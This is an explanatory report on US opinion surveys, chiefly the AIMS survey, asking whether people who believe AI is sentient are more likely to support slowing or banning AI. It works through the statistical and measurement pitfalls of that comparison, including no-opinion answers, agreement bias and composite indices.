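# Belief in AI sentience and support for restricting AI: what surveys show

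## The question and the surveys that can answer it

Since 2021, researchers have asked Americans whether they think any artificial intelligence (AI) system is sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. They also ask whether people would support a worldwide ban on developing sentience in machines. About 17% of American adults now think that some existing AI is sentient, and 69% support banning the creation of sentient AI, according to *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), Sentience Institute's press release on the latest round of its survey.

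Together, the two figures suggest that people want to stop AI because they think it can feel. Testing this requires checking whether, within one sample, people who think AI is sentient support restriction more often than people who do not. Restriction here means slowing AI development, regulating it more strictly or banning some kinds of AI.

The two percentages don't show whether people who believe that sentient AI exists are more likely than others to support the ban. In a group of 100 people matching the survey figures, 17 would hold the belief and 69 would support the ban. If all 17 believers are supporters, the other 52 supporters come from the 83 people who don't share the belief, so support is 100% among believers and 63% among everyone else. If all 69 supporters come from those 83, support is 0% among believers and 83% among the rest. Support could also be 69% in both groups. The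 published figures require only that 0.17*b* + 0.83*n* = 0.69, where *b* is the share of believers who support the ban and *n* is the share of everyone else who does, and many pairs of values satisfy this equation.

Belief in current sentience cannot account for most of the support for the ban. Even if every believer supports it, 52 of the 69 supporters, or three in four, are people who did not say that sentient AI exists. The institute's earlier reports leave "no opinion" answers out of the support figure, and if that was done here and about 15% of people answered that way, as in 2021, the minimum drops to about seven in ten. Belief could still make the believers themselves more or less likely to support the ban.

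### Why belief might matter, or might not

Someone who believes a machine has feelings may see it as a rival mind and want it stopped. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) expected that getting people in their experiments to think of an AI as sentient would increase both their sense of threat and their support for regulation. They could cite earlier work in which people found an AI with both intellect and emotions scarier than an AI with only one of the two.

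There is good evidence that people who fear AI more also support restricting it more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers that 1,099 American adults gave in 2023. With trust and demographic traits held constant, each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of higher perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The analysis did not include belief in sentience as a predictor, so it doesn't show whether people who believe AI is sentient fear it more.

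A person may also want to stop AI for the AI's own sake. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban, lasting until 2050, on research that aims at creating conscious machines or knowingly risks it. Metzinger, a philosopher, calls conscious experience on artificial hardware "synthetic phenomenology". His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
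2. Conscious machines could bring about such an increase, and it might be dramatic and irrevocable. They could come to outnumber humans by far, and they could suffer in ways that we are unable to detect.
3. Whoever wants to prevent this should also want to reduce our ignorance about consciousness and suffering.

The ban covers the time in between. Metzinger argues that until science has a good theory of either, nobody can calculate the risk, and that running an incalculable risk of that size is unethical. New evidence could end the ban early or extend it past 2050. But *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the argument as unsound and attributes it to a category error, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) places calls for a complete moratorium at the extreme end of the debate.

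Metzinger's argument starts from uncertainty and does not depend on any AI being sentient today. Someone who accepts it could support the ban and still answer "no" when asked whether current systems are sentient. Someone who thinks sentient AI already exists might decide a ban on creating it comes too late, and prefer rules on how to treat it. So even if sympathy motivates people, those who believe AI is sentient will not necessarily support the ban more than others do.

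Some early evidence also counts against the sympathy route. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) built a "caution index" partly with Metzinger's proposal in mind. It averages a person's support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. They found no correlation between this index and moral consideration for sentient AIs, meaning concern for their treatment and support for protecting them. If most people backed the bans out of sympathy, those with more moral consideration for sentient AIs should have scored higher on the index. This is a loose test, though, because two of the three bans have little to do with the suffering of machines.

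Belief in AI sentience could also lower support for restriction. People who find a chatbot warm and think it seems to have feelings may come to trust it, and Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI technologies were less inclined to slow or ban them. Using the same 2023 respondents, Sentience Institute reported that those who saw more mind in language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had more trust and warmer emotions towards AI, and were less cautious and felt less threatened. If seeing a mind in AI made people fear it, we would expect the opposite. But "mind" here was an average over 14 capacities, including rationality and friendliness, and only two of them were about feelings or emotions, so a person could score fairly high and still think that language models cannot suffer.

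There may also be no link between believing that AI is sentient and wanting to restrict it. People can oppose the creation of sentient AI much as they oppose human cloning, without thinking that anyone has done it. The results in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) fit this reading. Members of the public leaned towards acting now to regulate AI with subjective experience (an average of 0.81, where positive numbers mean agreement), and were neutral on average (0.01) about regulation that comes once such systems exist or are about to.

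### The AIMS survey

Researchers can choose between these expectations only if the same people have answered both questions. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running source of such answers from samples matched to the American adult population. Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit think tank, runs it.

*Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) describes the institute's mission as building evidence on how to expand humanity's moral circle and encouraging advocates to use that evidence. The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests people take into account. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* connects this work to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and names digital minds as the main focus. The people who run AIMS therefore hope society will come to take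 the interests of sentient machines seriously.

Two practices limit how much that hope can bias the results. The researchers preregister each main wave by publicly filing their methods in advance, and in 2021 they also filed numerical predictions, so they cannot change the plan unnoticed after seeing the answers. They also publish their data and analysis code, so anyone who doubts a comparison can rerun it. Preregistration does not cover every later use of the data. Bullock and colleagues, for instance, tested their hypotheses on answers that already existed. The institute would hardly have wished for the main result of 2026, a fall in concern for the welfare of AIs.

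There have been five main waves, with 86 questions common to all of them.

| Main wave | Fieldwork | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 |
| 2023 | April–June 2023 | 1,169 |
| 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 |
| 2025 | November 2025 | 1,151 |
| 2026 | November 2026 | 1,344 |

The institute also ran two supplements. The 2023 supplement, from May to July, covered AI risk, safety and regulation. Bullock and colleagues analysed 1,099 answers from it (the 2024 wave has the same sample size by coincidence). This supplement matters here because it asked about slowing AI development in general, while the main waves ask only about bans on particular things. The 2025 supplement covered reactions to AI's mental faculties.

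For each sample, the polling company Ipsos and other online providers fill quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income, so that the mix resembles the census. The quotas are never met perfectly, so the researchers weight the answers, counting people from under-represented groups as slightly more than one person each and people from over-represented groups as slightly less. Their method, raking, adjusts the weights to one trait after another until the sample matches the census on all six. Weighting reduces precision by a factor called the design effect. In 2021 it was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents gave about as much information as 1,232 / 1.308 = 942 people would have given without weights. Later samples needed less correction. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) gives an effective size of 1,109 for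 the 2023 wave.

The institute's margin of error of about ±3 percentage points applies to the whole sample, but this comparison involves a much smaller group. In 2026, 17% of the 1,344 respondents, or roughly 230 people, were believers. With support near 69%, the margin is about ±6 points for the believers' figure alone and about ±7 for the gap between believers and everyone else. If a single wave put ban support at 73% among believers and 68% among the rest, chance could easily explain the difference. Pooling the five waves would give nearly 6,000 respondents, including about a thousand believers, and reduce the margin on the gap to roughly ±3 points.

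Margins like these cover only random sampling error, not the differences between people who sign up for online surveys and people who never would, which can be large. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the 2024 questions to a second sample of 1,510 adults from Prolific, a platform many academics use to recruit participants. In that sample, 57% supported the ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in the main sample, and 11% thought sentient AI exists, compared with 17%. Differences in traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained less than 8% of the gap on the caution index, so adjusting for those traits would have left most of the gap.

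The sample with fewer believers also had fewer supporters of the ban, but as with the press release, this does not show that belief and support are linked. The two samples differ in many ways, and group averages do not show which people gave both answers.

People often call AIMS a panel, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an academic paper on the early waves, describes the study as longitudinal. In a panel study, researchers go back to the same people. AIMS takes new people each time, which makes it a repeated cross-section. (The confusion probably owes something to the recruiting firms, which call their pools of volunteers "panels".)

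This means AIMS cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. If belief in AI sentience and support for a ban both rose between two waves, the data could not show whether the new believers were also the new supporters, or which attitude changed first. Researchers can use AIMS to compare believers with everyone else within each wave and, separately, to track how the national averages change.

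### Correlation, confounders and mediators

A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two answers rise and fall together. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship between them, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. By a traditional rule of thumb in psychology, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The institute's report on the 2023 supplement also mentions a scale with lower thresholds of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41, based on the effects found in preregistered studies. Because believers are so scarce, even a wide gap between them and everyone else produces a modest correlation. If 90% of believers and 65% of everyone else supported a ban, the correlation would be only about 0.2.

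A correlation alone doesn't show why two things are linked. Suppose a study finds that dog owners have lower blood pressure than other people. Dogs need walks, and walking lowers blood pressure, so walking may be a *mediator*, a step through which one thing affects the other. But suppose older people are less likely to own dogs and have higher blood pressure anyway. Age is then a *confounder*, a trait that influences both, and it would produce a link even if owning a dog had no effect on blood pressure. Confounders can also hide a link. If doctors tell patients with high blood pressure to get a dog, owners start out less healthy, and the benefit of walking may not appear in the data.

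Analysts can adjust for a confounder by comparing people who are alike on it, such as dog owners and non-owners of the same age. Doing the same with a mediator is a mistake. If owning a dog improves health by making people walk more, comparing owners and non-owners who walk equally far hides that benefit. Fear and trust may be mediators between belief in AI sentience and support for restricting AI. An analyst who compares only people who feel equally threatened by AI will miss any effect that belief has through fear.

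Effects through different mediators can also cancel out. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that belief raises fear by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of fear raises support for a ban by 0.5. The effect through fear is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If belief also raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust lowers support by 0.3, the effect through trust is -0.09. The total effect of 0.01 would be too small to detect in a survey of this size, even though belief would be changing people's views through both fear and trust.

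## How surveys measure belief that AI is sentient

Researchers comparing believers with other people can use AIMS to define a believer in several ways. In 2023, about 10% of American adults said ChatGPT was sentient, 19% said at least one existing AI was, and 38% thought sentient AI could be possible at some point.

### The questions in AIMS

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports most of the 2023 results below. The ChatGPT question comes from that year's supplement, and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites the result.

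| Question | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist [...] are sentient?" | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure |
| "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" | about 10% yes |
| "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?" | 38.2% yes |
| Guess how many years from now robots/AIs will be sentient | 20.0% already, 10.0% never |
| How likely sentient robots/AIs are within 100 years | 64.1% on average |

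The question about existing AIs gives the current year in brackets so that people don't count machines they expect later. The 17% that Sentience Institute reported for 2026 comes from this question too. But the question asks about *any* AI, so one example is enough for a yes. The survey also defines "robots/AIs" broadly, covering robots, computer programs that solve problems, and virtual copies of human brains. Some people may say yes because of a humanoid robot they saw on television, or a system they suspect a laboratory is keeping secret. Even if everyone who called ChatGPT sentient also said yes to the broader question, nearly half of those who said yes to it (about 9 in 19) did not think ChatGPT was sentient.

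The same person can count as a believer on one question and a disbeliever on another. Suppose someone thinks that chatbots feel nothing but that a laboratory will build a machine with feelings in about 15 years. They would say no when asked whether ChatGPT or any existing AI is sentient, yes when asked whether sentient AI could ever be possible, and 15 when asked how many years away it is. If they also support a ban, an analyst who used the possibility question to define belief would count them as evidence that believers want restriction, though they don't think any AI is sentient today.

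In the question about years, respondents type 0 if they think sentient AI already exists and -1 if they think it never will. Pauketat and colleagues note in their 2023 report that these codes were reversed in 2021. Anyone who typed 0 that year to mean "zero years from now" was recorded as answering "never", so the 2021 figure for "already" may be too low.

Requiring people to type a number also produces definite answers from people without definite views. In the first wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that people showed more uncertainty when they could choose "not sure" than when they had to give a figure. In 2023, only 10.0% typed the code for "never", but in 2024, 25% said that sentient AI could never be possible. Unless opinion shifted a lot between the two waves, many people who rule out sentient AI when asked directly will still give a date for it when asked to guess.

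The "already" answers also lower the median forecast, which was five years in 2023. The calculation excludes "never" answers and counts "already" as zero years. Of every 100 respondents, 10 are excluded, 20 count as zero and 70 name a future date. The median is the middle of the remaining 90 answers, so at most about 25 of the 70 people who named a future date guessed less than five years.

The direct question about existing AIs is the best of these for measuring belief about today's systems, and the "already" answer to the question of when the first sentient AI will exist is a useful check on it. Someone who says that a sentient AI already exists and then guesses that the first one is 20 years away has probably misread a question or stopped paying attention.

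### The mind perception index

In AIMS, people also rate how capable current AIs are of "experiencing emotions", "having feelings", "thinking analytically" and "being rational", from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The ratings for emotions and feelings capture finer differences of opinion than a yes-or-no question, but they don't show what score counts as belief. A person who gives feelings a 20 may mean that AI feels a little, or that there is a small chance it feels anything, and could honestly answer "no" or "not sure" to the question about sentience.

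The main survey's mind perception index is the average of all four ratings, which means that people with opposite views can get the same score:

| Respondent (invented) | Emotions | Feelings | Analytical thinking | Rationality | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a clever machine that feels nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Sees some of everything | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Sees an emotional but muddled machine | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 45 |

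Pauketat and colleagues report that the index averaged 45.6 in the 2024 wave. The average would have been the same if everyone had rated both feeling items at 0 and both reasoning items at about 91. The index can also rise without any change in belief about sentience. It rose between 2021 and 2023, particularly because people thought AI had become better at analytical thinking, while the share who said that a sentient AI exists stayed at 18% to 19%.

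The 14-capacity index from the 2023 supplement combines even more separate opinions. People who saw more mind in language models on this index were less cautious. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) ran a factor analysis on the ratings, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, assuming that each group reflects one underlying opinion. They found three groups.

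| Group | Capacities | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-relational | Rationality, analytical thinking, friendliness, keeping human-safe goals, understanding and upholding human values, situational awareness, self-control, self-awareness | 39% |
| Self-direction | Seeking power, having its own motivations, deciding its own goals | 22% |
| Affective-experiential | Feelings, emotions | 12% |

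(Self-awareness fits the first two groups about equally well.)

This analysis gives a good reason not to treat the 14 ratings as one opinion, although the index averages them. A model in which they all reflected a single underlying view of the machine's "mind" fitted the answers badly, with an error score of 0.174, where 0.08 or less counts as good. With three groups of ratings, the error fell to 0.060.

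We need the ratings themselves, not the 12%, to learn how much feeling people see in language models. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may see digital minds as having more cognitive and relational capacities than experiential ones, partly because the cognitive-relational factor explained more of the variance. But the share a factor explains depends on how many questions it contains. A factor that explained two of the 14 ratings perfectly and the other 12 not at all would account for 2/14, or 14%, of the variance. With only two questions about feelings, 12% is close to what we would expect even if people had strong and varied opinions about whether language models feel.

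The index has only two items about feelings, which limits what it can measure. Someone who went from denying that language models have any emotions or feelings to crediting them fully with both would move up by only a seventh of the scale. The index's correlation with support for a ban combines the correlations for all 14 items, so the two feeling items can correlate with support in the opposite direction from the index as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers and ratings that are all equally spread out, that the nine cognitive-relational ratings each correlate with support for a ban at -0.2, the three self-direction ratings at 0 and the two feeling ratings at +0.2. These correlations add up to 9 × (-0.2) + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.2 = -1.4, so the index would correlate negatively with support for a ban, even though people who credited the models with feelings tended to support one more.

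Some of the capacity ratings are also close to being safety ratings. People who think that language models keep human-safe goals, uphold human values and are friendly have little reason to feel threatened by them. A negative correlation between this index and caution is therefore good evidence that people who think well of language models overall are less worried about AI, but not that believing AI can suffer makes people less cautious. Correlating only the two feeling ratings with caution would come closer to testing that.

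Other researchers measure feeling and thinking separately. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributing "experience" to a model, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributing intelligence to it. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, an evolutionary account of how people respond to AI, Colombatto and colleagues' experiment found that the two attributions related differently to people's trust in a model's advice. If that also holds for trust in AI generally, averaging the two could hide the links that matter for this report. Ladak and colleagues also used separate scales for agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain and pleasure), and their factor analysis supported this separation.

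### Consciousness on a sliding scale

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming had 300 Americans read a short description of ChatGPT and then answer questions about its mental states. The science news site Live Science reports that 67% attributed to it some possibility of self-awareness or phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be ChatGPT. Live Science covered the study in 2024 under a headline stating that most ChatGPT users think AI models have conscious experiences.

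The 67% figure seems to conflict with the 10% who told AIMS that ChatGPT was sentient. Consciousness and sentience differ slightly, since a being could in principle have experiences without any of them being pleasant or unpleasant. But most of the gap probably comes from how each study counts belief. The 67% includes people who thought consciousness in ChatGPT was possible but unlikely, and the headline counted them as believers. Many of them would answer "no" or "not sure" to a plain question. When AIMS asked about sentience in existing AIs in 2023, 19% said yes, while 58% said either yes or not sure, which is much closer to 67%.

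A newer study found a similar result in a second country, Poland, with a larger sample. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% gave it at least a minimal amount. The 74% includes people who chose 5 as well as people who chose 95, so it is a poor measure of how many are convinced that ChatGPT is conscious.

Average ratings give a much more sceptical picture. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 Americans a random half of a list of 26 entities, from inanimate objects to animals, people and AIs, and had them rate each one's capacity for pain and pleasure. On average, participants rated ChatGPT about level with a rock. Even the AI with the highest score, a robot dog called Jennie, came out far below an ant. The rocks and ants matter here, because they give respondents something to compare an AI with, which a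 lone question about ChatGPT does not. (The sample came from Prolific, where belief in AI sentience is less common than in the main AIMS sample.)

People can be just as doubtful about machines that don't exist yet. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined future AIs that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants still attributed very little consciousness to them, defined as the capacity for subjective experience. In AIMS, however, people put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 64.1% on average. The studies used different words, scales and scenarios, so it isn't possible to tell which difference explains the gap, but a forecast in one survey doesn't reliably predict what people will say about a particular machine in another.

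### What to do with "not sure"

In both 2023 and 2024, people in the main sample who were unsure whether any existing AI is sentient outnumbered those who said yes by more than two to one. Researchers testing whether belief in AI sentience is linked to support for restricting AI have to decide how to treat the unsure respondents. They can count them with those who said no, which compares believers with everyone else, or leave them out, which compares believers with disbelievers. Leaving them out also raises the share of believers in 2023 from 19% to 31%, because the total is smaller.

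Grouping unsure people with disbelievers can change the result. Suppose that 75% of believers, 70% of disbelievers and 55% of unsure people support a ban (again, invented figures). Believers are 5 points ahead of disbelievers but 12 points ahead of everyone else, because the unsure group lowers the combined average. Most of the apparent effect of belief would be a difference between people who have an opinion and people who don't.

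In the AIMS indices, a "no opinion" answer on a ban counts as 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7. The average on the caution index in 2024 was 4.8, so people who express no view on either sentience or bans are counted as unsure about sentience and appear slightly less supportive of bans than average. Merging them with people who don't believe AI is sentient makes believers look a bit more restrictive than they are. It is safer to report believers, disbelievers and unsure respondents separately.

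The question about years suggests that few of the unsure respondents believe AI is already sentient. It has no "not sure" option, so they had to pick an answer, yet only 20.0% of all respondents chose "already", compared with the 18.8% who said yes to the direct question. If nearly all of those who said yes also chose "already", almost none of the unsure respondents did. Some people may have switched in each direction, which the totals can't reveal. Part of the uncertainty may also come from unfamiliarity with AI. In the 2024 comparison sample from Prolific, whose members had more experience with AI, 25% were unsure and 64% said no, compared with 38% and 45% in the main sample.

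### Careless answers, definitions and question order

A few careless respondents can distort the results for a small group. Suppose that 6 in every 100 people pick one of the three answers at random, so that two of them say yes and two say no. If 17 people say yes in total and 45 say no, the random answers make up 12% of the believers but only 4% of those who say no. People who say yes as a joke add to the distortion, because all of them are counted as believers. Carelessness is not rare in online studies. Ladak and colleagues excluded 133 of the 1,108 people they recruited (12%) for failing at least one of four attention checks, though failing one check doesn't mean that someone answered everything at random.

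Random answers usually weaken a real link between belief in AI sentience and support for the ban, but people who agree with any statement they are shown can create a false one. Suppose that 5 in 100 respondents say yes to both questions without thinking, and that the two answers are unrelated among everyone else. With the 2026 totals (17% believers and 69% support for the ban), measured support would be about 77% among believers and 67% among the rest, a 10-point gap produced entirely by the people who agreed without thinking.

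The 2023 supplement includes an attention check, an item with the instruction to choose "Agree", but a person who agrees with everything can pass without reading it. The questions about which companies and systems people have heard of provide a better filter. The researchers added three decoy names there, including "Talos Systems" and a "singular classifier", to check the accuracy of the other answers. If a link between belief and support for restriction disappeared once an analyst removed everyone who claimed to know the decoys, careless or boastful answers would be the likely cause. In the main waves, an analyst can instead check whether people who say that sentient AI exists also answer "already" when asked how many years away it is.

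AIMS respondents see a definition of sentience next to the questions that use the word. This should prevent some mistaken yes answers, such as those from people who think "sentient" means "very intelligent" or "able to sense its surroundings". But the definition could also lead some people to answer yes mistakenly, because defining sentient robots matter-of-factly makes them sound like an ordinary part of the world. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 report that the survey probably implied that AI sentience was possible. Nobody has published a test in which half of an AIMS sample gets the definition and half doesn't, so the size of either effect is unknown.

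Question order may also affect how people answer the question about existing AIs. In the 2021 questionnaire, which later waves largely kept, the sections on moral consideration and AI's place in society came before the questions on whether and when AI will be sentient. Respondents had therefore already said whether sentient AIs deserve respect, whether AI might harm them, and whether they support a global ban on developing sentience in machines. Supporting that ban may make someone slightly more likely to believe that sentient AI already exists.

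## How surveys measure support for restricting AI

In the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, 49% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, and 71% supported regulation that slows AI down. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AIMS results for 2021 and 2023.

| Question | Survey | Support | Percentage of |
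|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development is "too fast" | 2023 supplement | 48.9% | everyone |
| Six-month pause on some AI development | 2023 supplement | 69.1% or 65.9%, depending on the introduction | everyone |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 2023 supplement | 71.3% | people with an opinion |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 2023 supplement | 71.0% | people with an opinion |
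| Ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 2023 supplement | 62.9% | people with an opinion |
| Global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 2023 supplement | 64.4% | people with an opinion |
| Global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 2023 main wave | 61.5% | people with an opinion |
| The same ban | 2023 supplement | 69.5% | people with an opinion |
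| The same ban | 2026 main wave | about 69% | probably people with an opinion |

The first four questions are about slowing AI, the next two about banning very powerful AI, and the rest about banning sentient AI. People can want one of these things without the others. A teacher who wants schools to have time to adapt to chatbots may support a slowdown but not object to superhuman AI in 30 years. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases may want it to advance as fast as possible but never become sentient. Someone who thinks machines can't be sentient may see no point in banning sentient AI but still want strict limits on other AI.

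The data centre question is also harder to interpret now than it was in 2023, when people who supported the ban were probably worried about superhuman AI. By the autumn of 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major US election races, so some people who agree with the same statement now might just not want one built near them.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

More people say AI is moving too fast now than in 2023. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the US and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while AIMS relies on volunteers.

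The rise from 49% to 64% may look bigger than it is, because 18.6% of AIMS respondents answered "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60% (48.9 / 81.4), which would make the increase only four points.

But this correction probably goes too far. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63% of people surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, even though 16% said they were not sure. The two polls differ mainly in the share who answered "about right" or "too slowly", which was 21% in Pew's survey and 35% in AP-NORC's. When people who would like to say "not sure" have to pick another answer, most seem to choose one of those two rather than "too fast". If so, the increase since 2023 is close to 15 points.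 This is only the most likely reading, because the polls took place seven months apart and worded the question differently.

Other pollsters also find that majorities think AI is advancing too fast, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans varies. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. In a poll a few weeks later, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In the AP-NORC poll, the gap was 22 points (76% and 54%).

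People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. AIMS respondents react to each statement separately, so they can agree with both a slowdown and a ban. The bans also cover particular kinds of AI, so a person can support all of them and still want AI development to continue.

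### What happens to people with no opinion

For most policy statements in AIMS, respondents choose one of six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or choose "no opinion". The published figures count even "somewhat agree" as support and leave out everyone who chose "no opinion".

Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, gives the numbers needed to put those people back in for the sentience ban. In 2021, 57.68% of people with an opinion supported the ban, and 16.86% of all respondents had no opinion. Supporters were therefore 0.5768 × (1 − 0.1686) = 48% of everyone, and opponents were 35%. The ban had a majority among people with a view, but slightly less than half of the public supported it. (Even 48% would have surprised the 35 people who tried to predict the result on the forecasting site Metaculus.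 Their median guess was 24.4%.)

Leaving out people with no opinion also makes it hard to compare policies. The 71% support for regulation that slows AI excludes them, while the 69% support for a six-month pause is a share of all respondents, including those who were not sure. If 17% had no opinion about regulation, as with the sentience ban in 2021, its supporters would be 59% of all respondents, about ten points below the pause rather than two points above it.

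It can even hide a difference between believers and other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers look like this:

| Out of 100 people | Support the ban | Oppose it | No opinion | Support among everyone | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 65 | 30 | 5 | 65% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 55 | 25 | 20 | 55% | 69% |

In this example, support for the ban is ten points higher among people who believe AI is sentient, but the gap disappears when the analyst drops people with no opinion. Believers are more likely to have an opinion, so a larger share of them also oppose the ban. An analyst should report the percentage of each group that supports the ban, opposes it, or has no opinion.

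### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort than thinking it through. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It inflates support for almost every policy in AIMS, because most of the statements begin with "I support".

The 2023 supplement allows a check on consistency, because respondents rated both the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and its opposite, which begins with "I oppose". Sentience Institute reports that 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second. These add up to 108%, so if the same people had opinions on both, at least 8% agreed with two contradictory statements. The share could be higher, because some people may have disagreed with both. Some may also have read too quickly and missed the word "oppose".

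Judging by the reversed statement alone, 63% support regulation that slows AI. The true figure is probably between 63% and 71%, so agreement bias may add several points to measured support, but it can't explain why a majority is in favor.

Agreement bias helps explain why far more people supported regulation to slow AI (71%) than said AI was moving too fast (49%). Allowing for it lowers the first figure, and excluding people who were not sure raises the second to 60%. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who think the current pace is fine but wouldn't mind if regulation slowed it a bit.

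Agreement bias can also create a false link between two attitudes, as in the earlier example where 5 people in 100 said yes to everything. Responses to the reversed statement suggest that at least that many people may agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Not all of them will say yes to the sentience question, though, because it offers "no" and "not sure" as answers and doesn't ask people to agree with a statement.

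In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues considered whether agreement bias had inflated concern for AIs. They were somewhat reassured that people also agreed with less friendly statements, such as that AI may be harmful and should be subservient to humans. This suggests that people weren't just trying to look kind, but it doesn't rule out agreement bias, because someone who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too.

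Averaging a statement with its reverse removes most of the effect of people's tendency to agree with any statement. If someone answers "agree" to both regulation statements, each answer is a 6 on the seven-point scale that AIMS uses for its indices. The analyst flips the second answer from 6 to 2, so the average is 4, the middle of the scale. Someone who consistently supports regulation answers 6 to the first statement and 2 to its reverse, which flips to 6, so their average is 6. The statement on banning sentient AI has no reversed version in either the 2021 questionnaire or the supplement, so analysts can't correct its figures this way.

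### Arguments in the question, and questions around it

The supplement's two questions about a six-month pause had different introductions. One mentioned the technology leaders who had signed an open letter calling for a pause and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The other quoted critics of the letter, who expected AI research to bring enormous social and economic benefits. Support was 69.1% after the first introduction and 65.9% after the second.

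This suggests that support for a pause is fairly stable, but the comparison probably understates the effect of the arguments. Pauketat and colleagues list both questions in one questionnaire and don't mention splitting the sample. If each person answered both, many would have given the same answer twice to stay consistent. Showing each introduction to a random half of the sample would be a stronger test.

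The details of a pause may also affect support less than the general idea of pausing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Such a pause could last for decades, yet it was almost as popular as the six-month pause had been two years earlier.

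Some pollsters ask people to choose between two policies, so that respondents can't simply agree with a single statement. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is lower than the 71% in AIMS almost entirely because it counts people who chose neither side. Excluding them gives 59 / (59 + 25), or 70%.

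How pollsters word the options can also matter a lot. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people are against being careful, and an AI company could describe its current plans that way, so this result is weak evidence about support for any actual restriction. A more detailed question can also bring out opposition. Sentience Institute mentions another polling group's short and longer versions of a question. In both, 72% wanted to slow AI down, but the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the longer one.

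The same statement can receive different levels of support when the rest of the questionnaire changes. In 2023, people in the main wave and the supplement rated the same statement about banning sentient AI, and the fieldwork overlapped. Support was eight points higher in the supplement (69.5% against 61.5%). Support for banning AI-enhanced humans (71.1% against 65.8%) and robot-human hybrids (72.3% against 67.8%) was about five points higher. Anthis and colleagues list chance among the possible explanations, but chance would rarely produce an eight-point gap between samples of this size.

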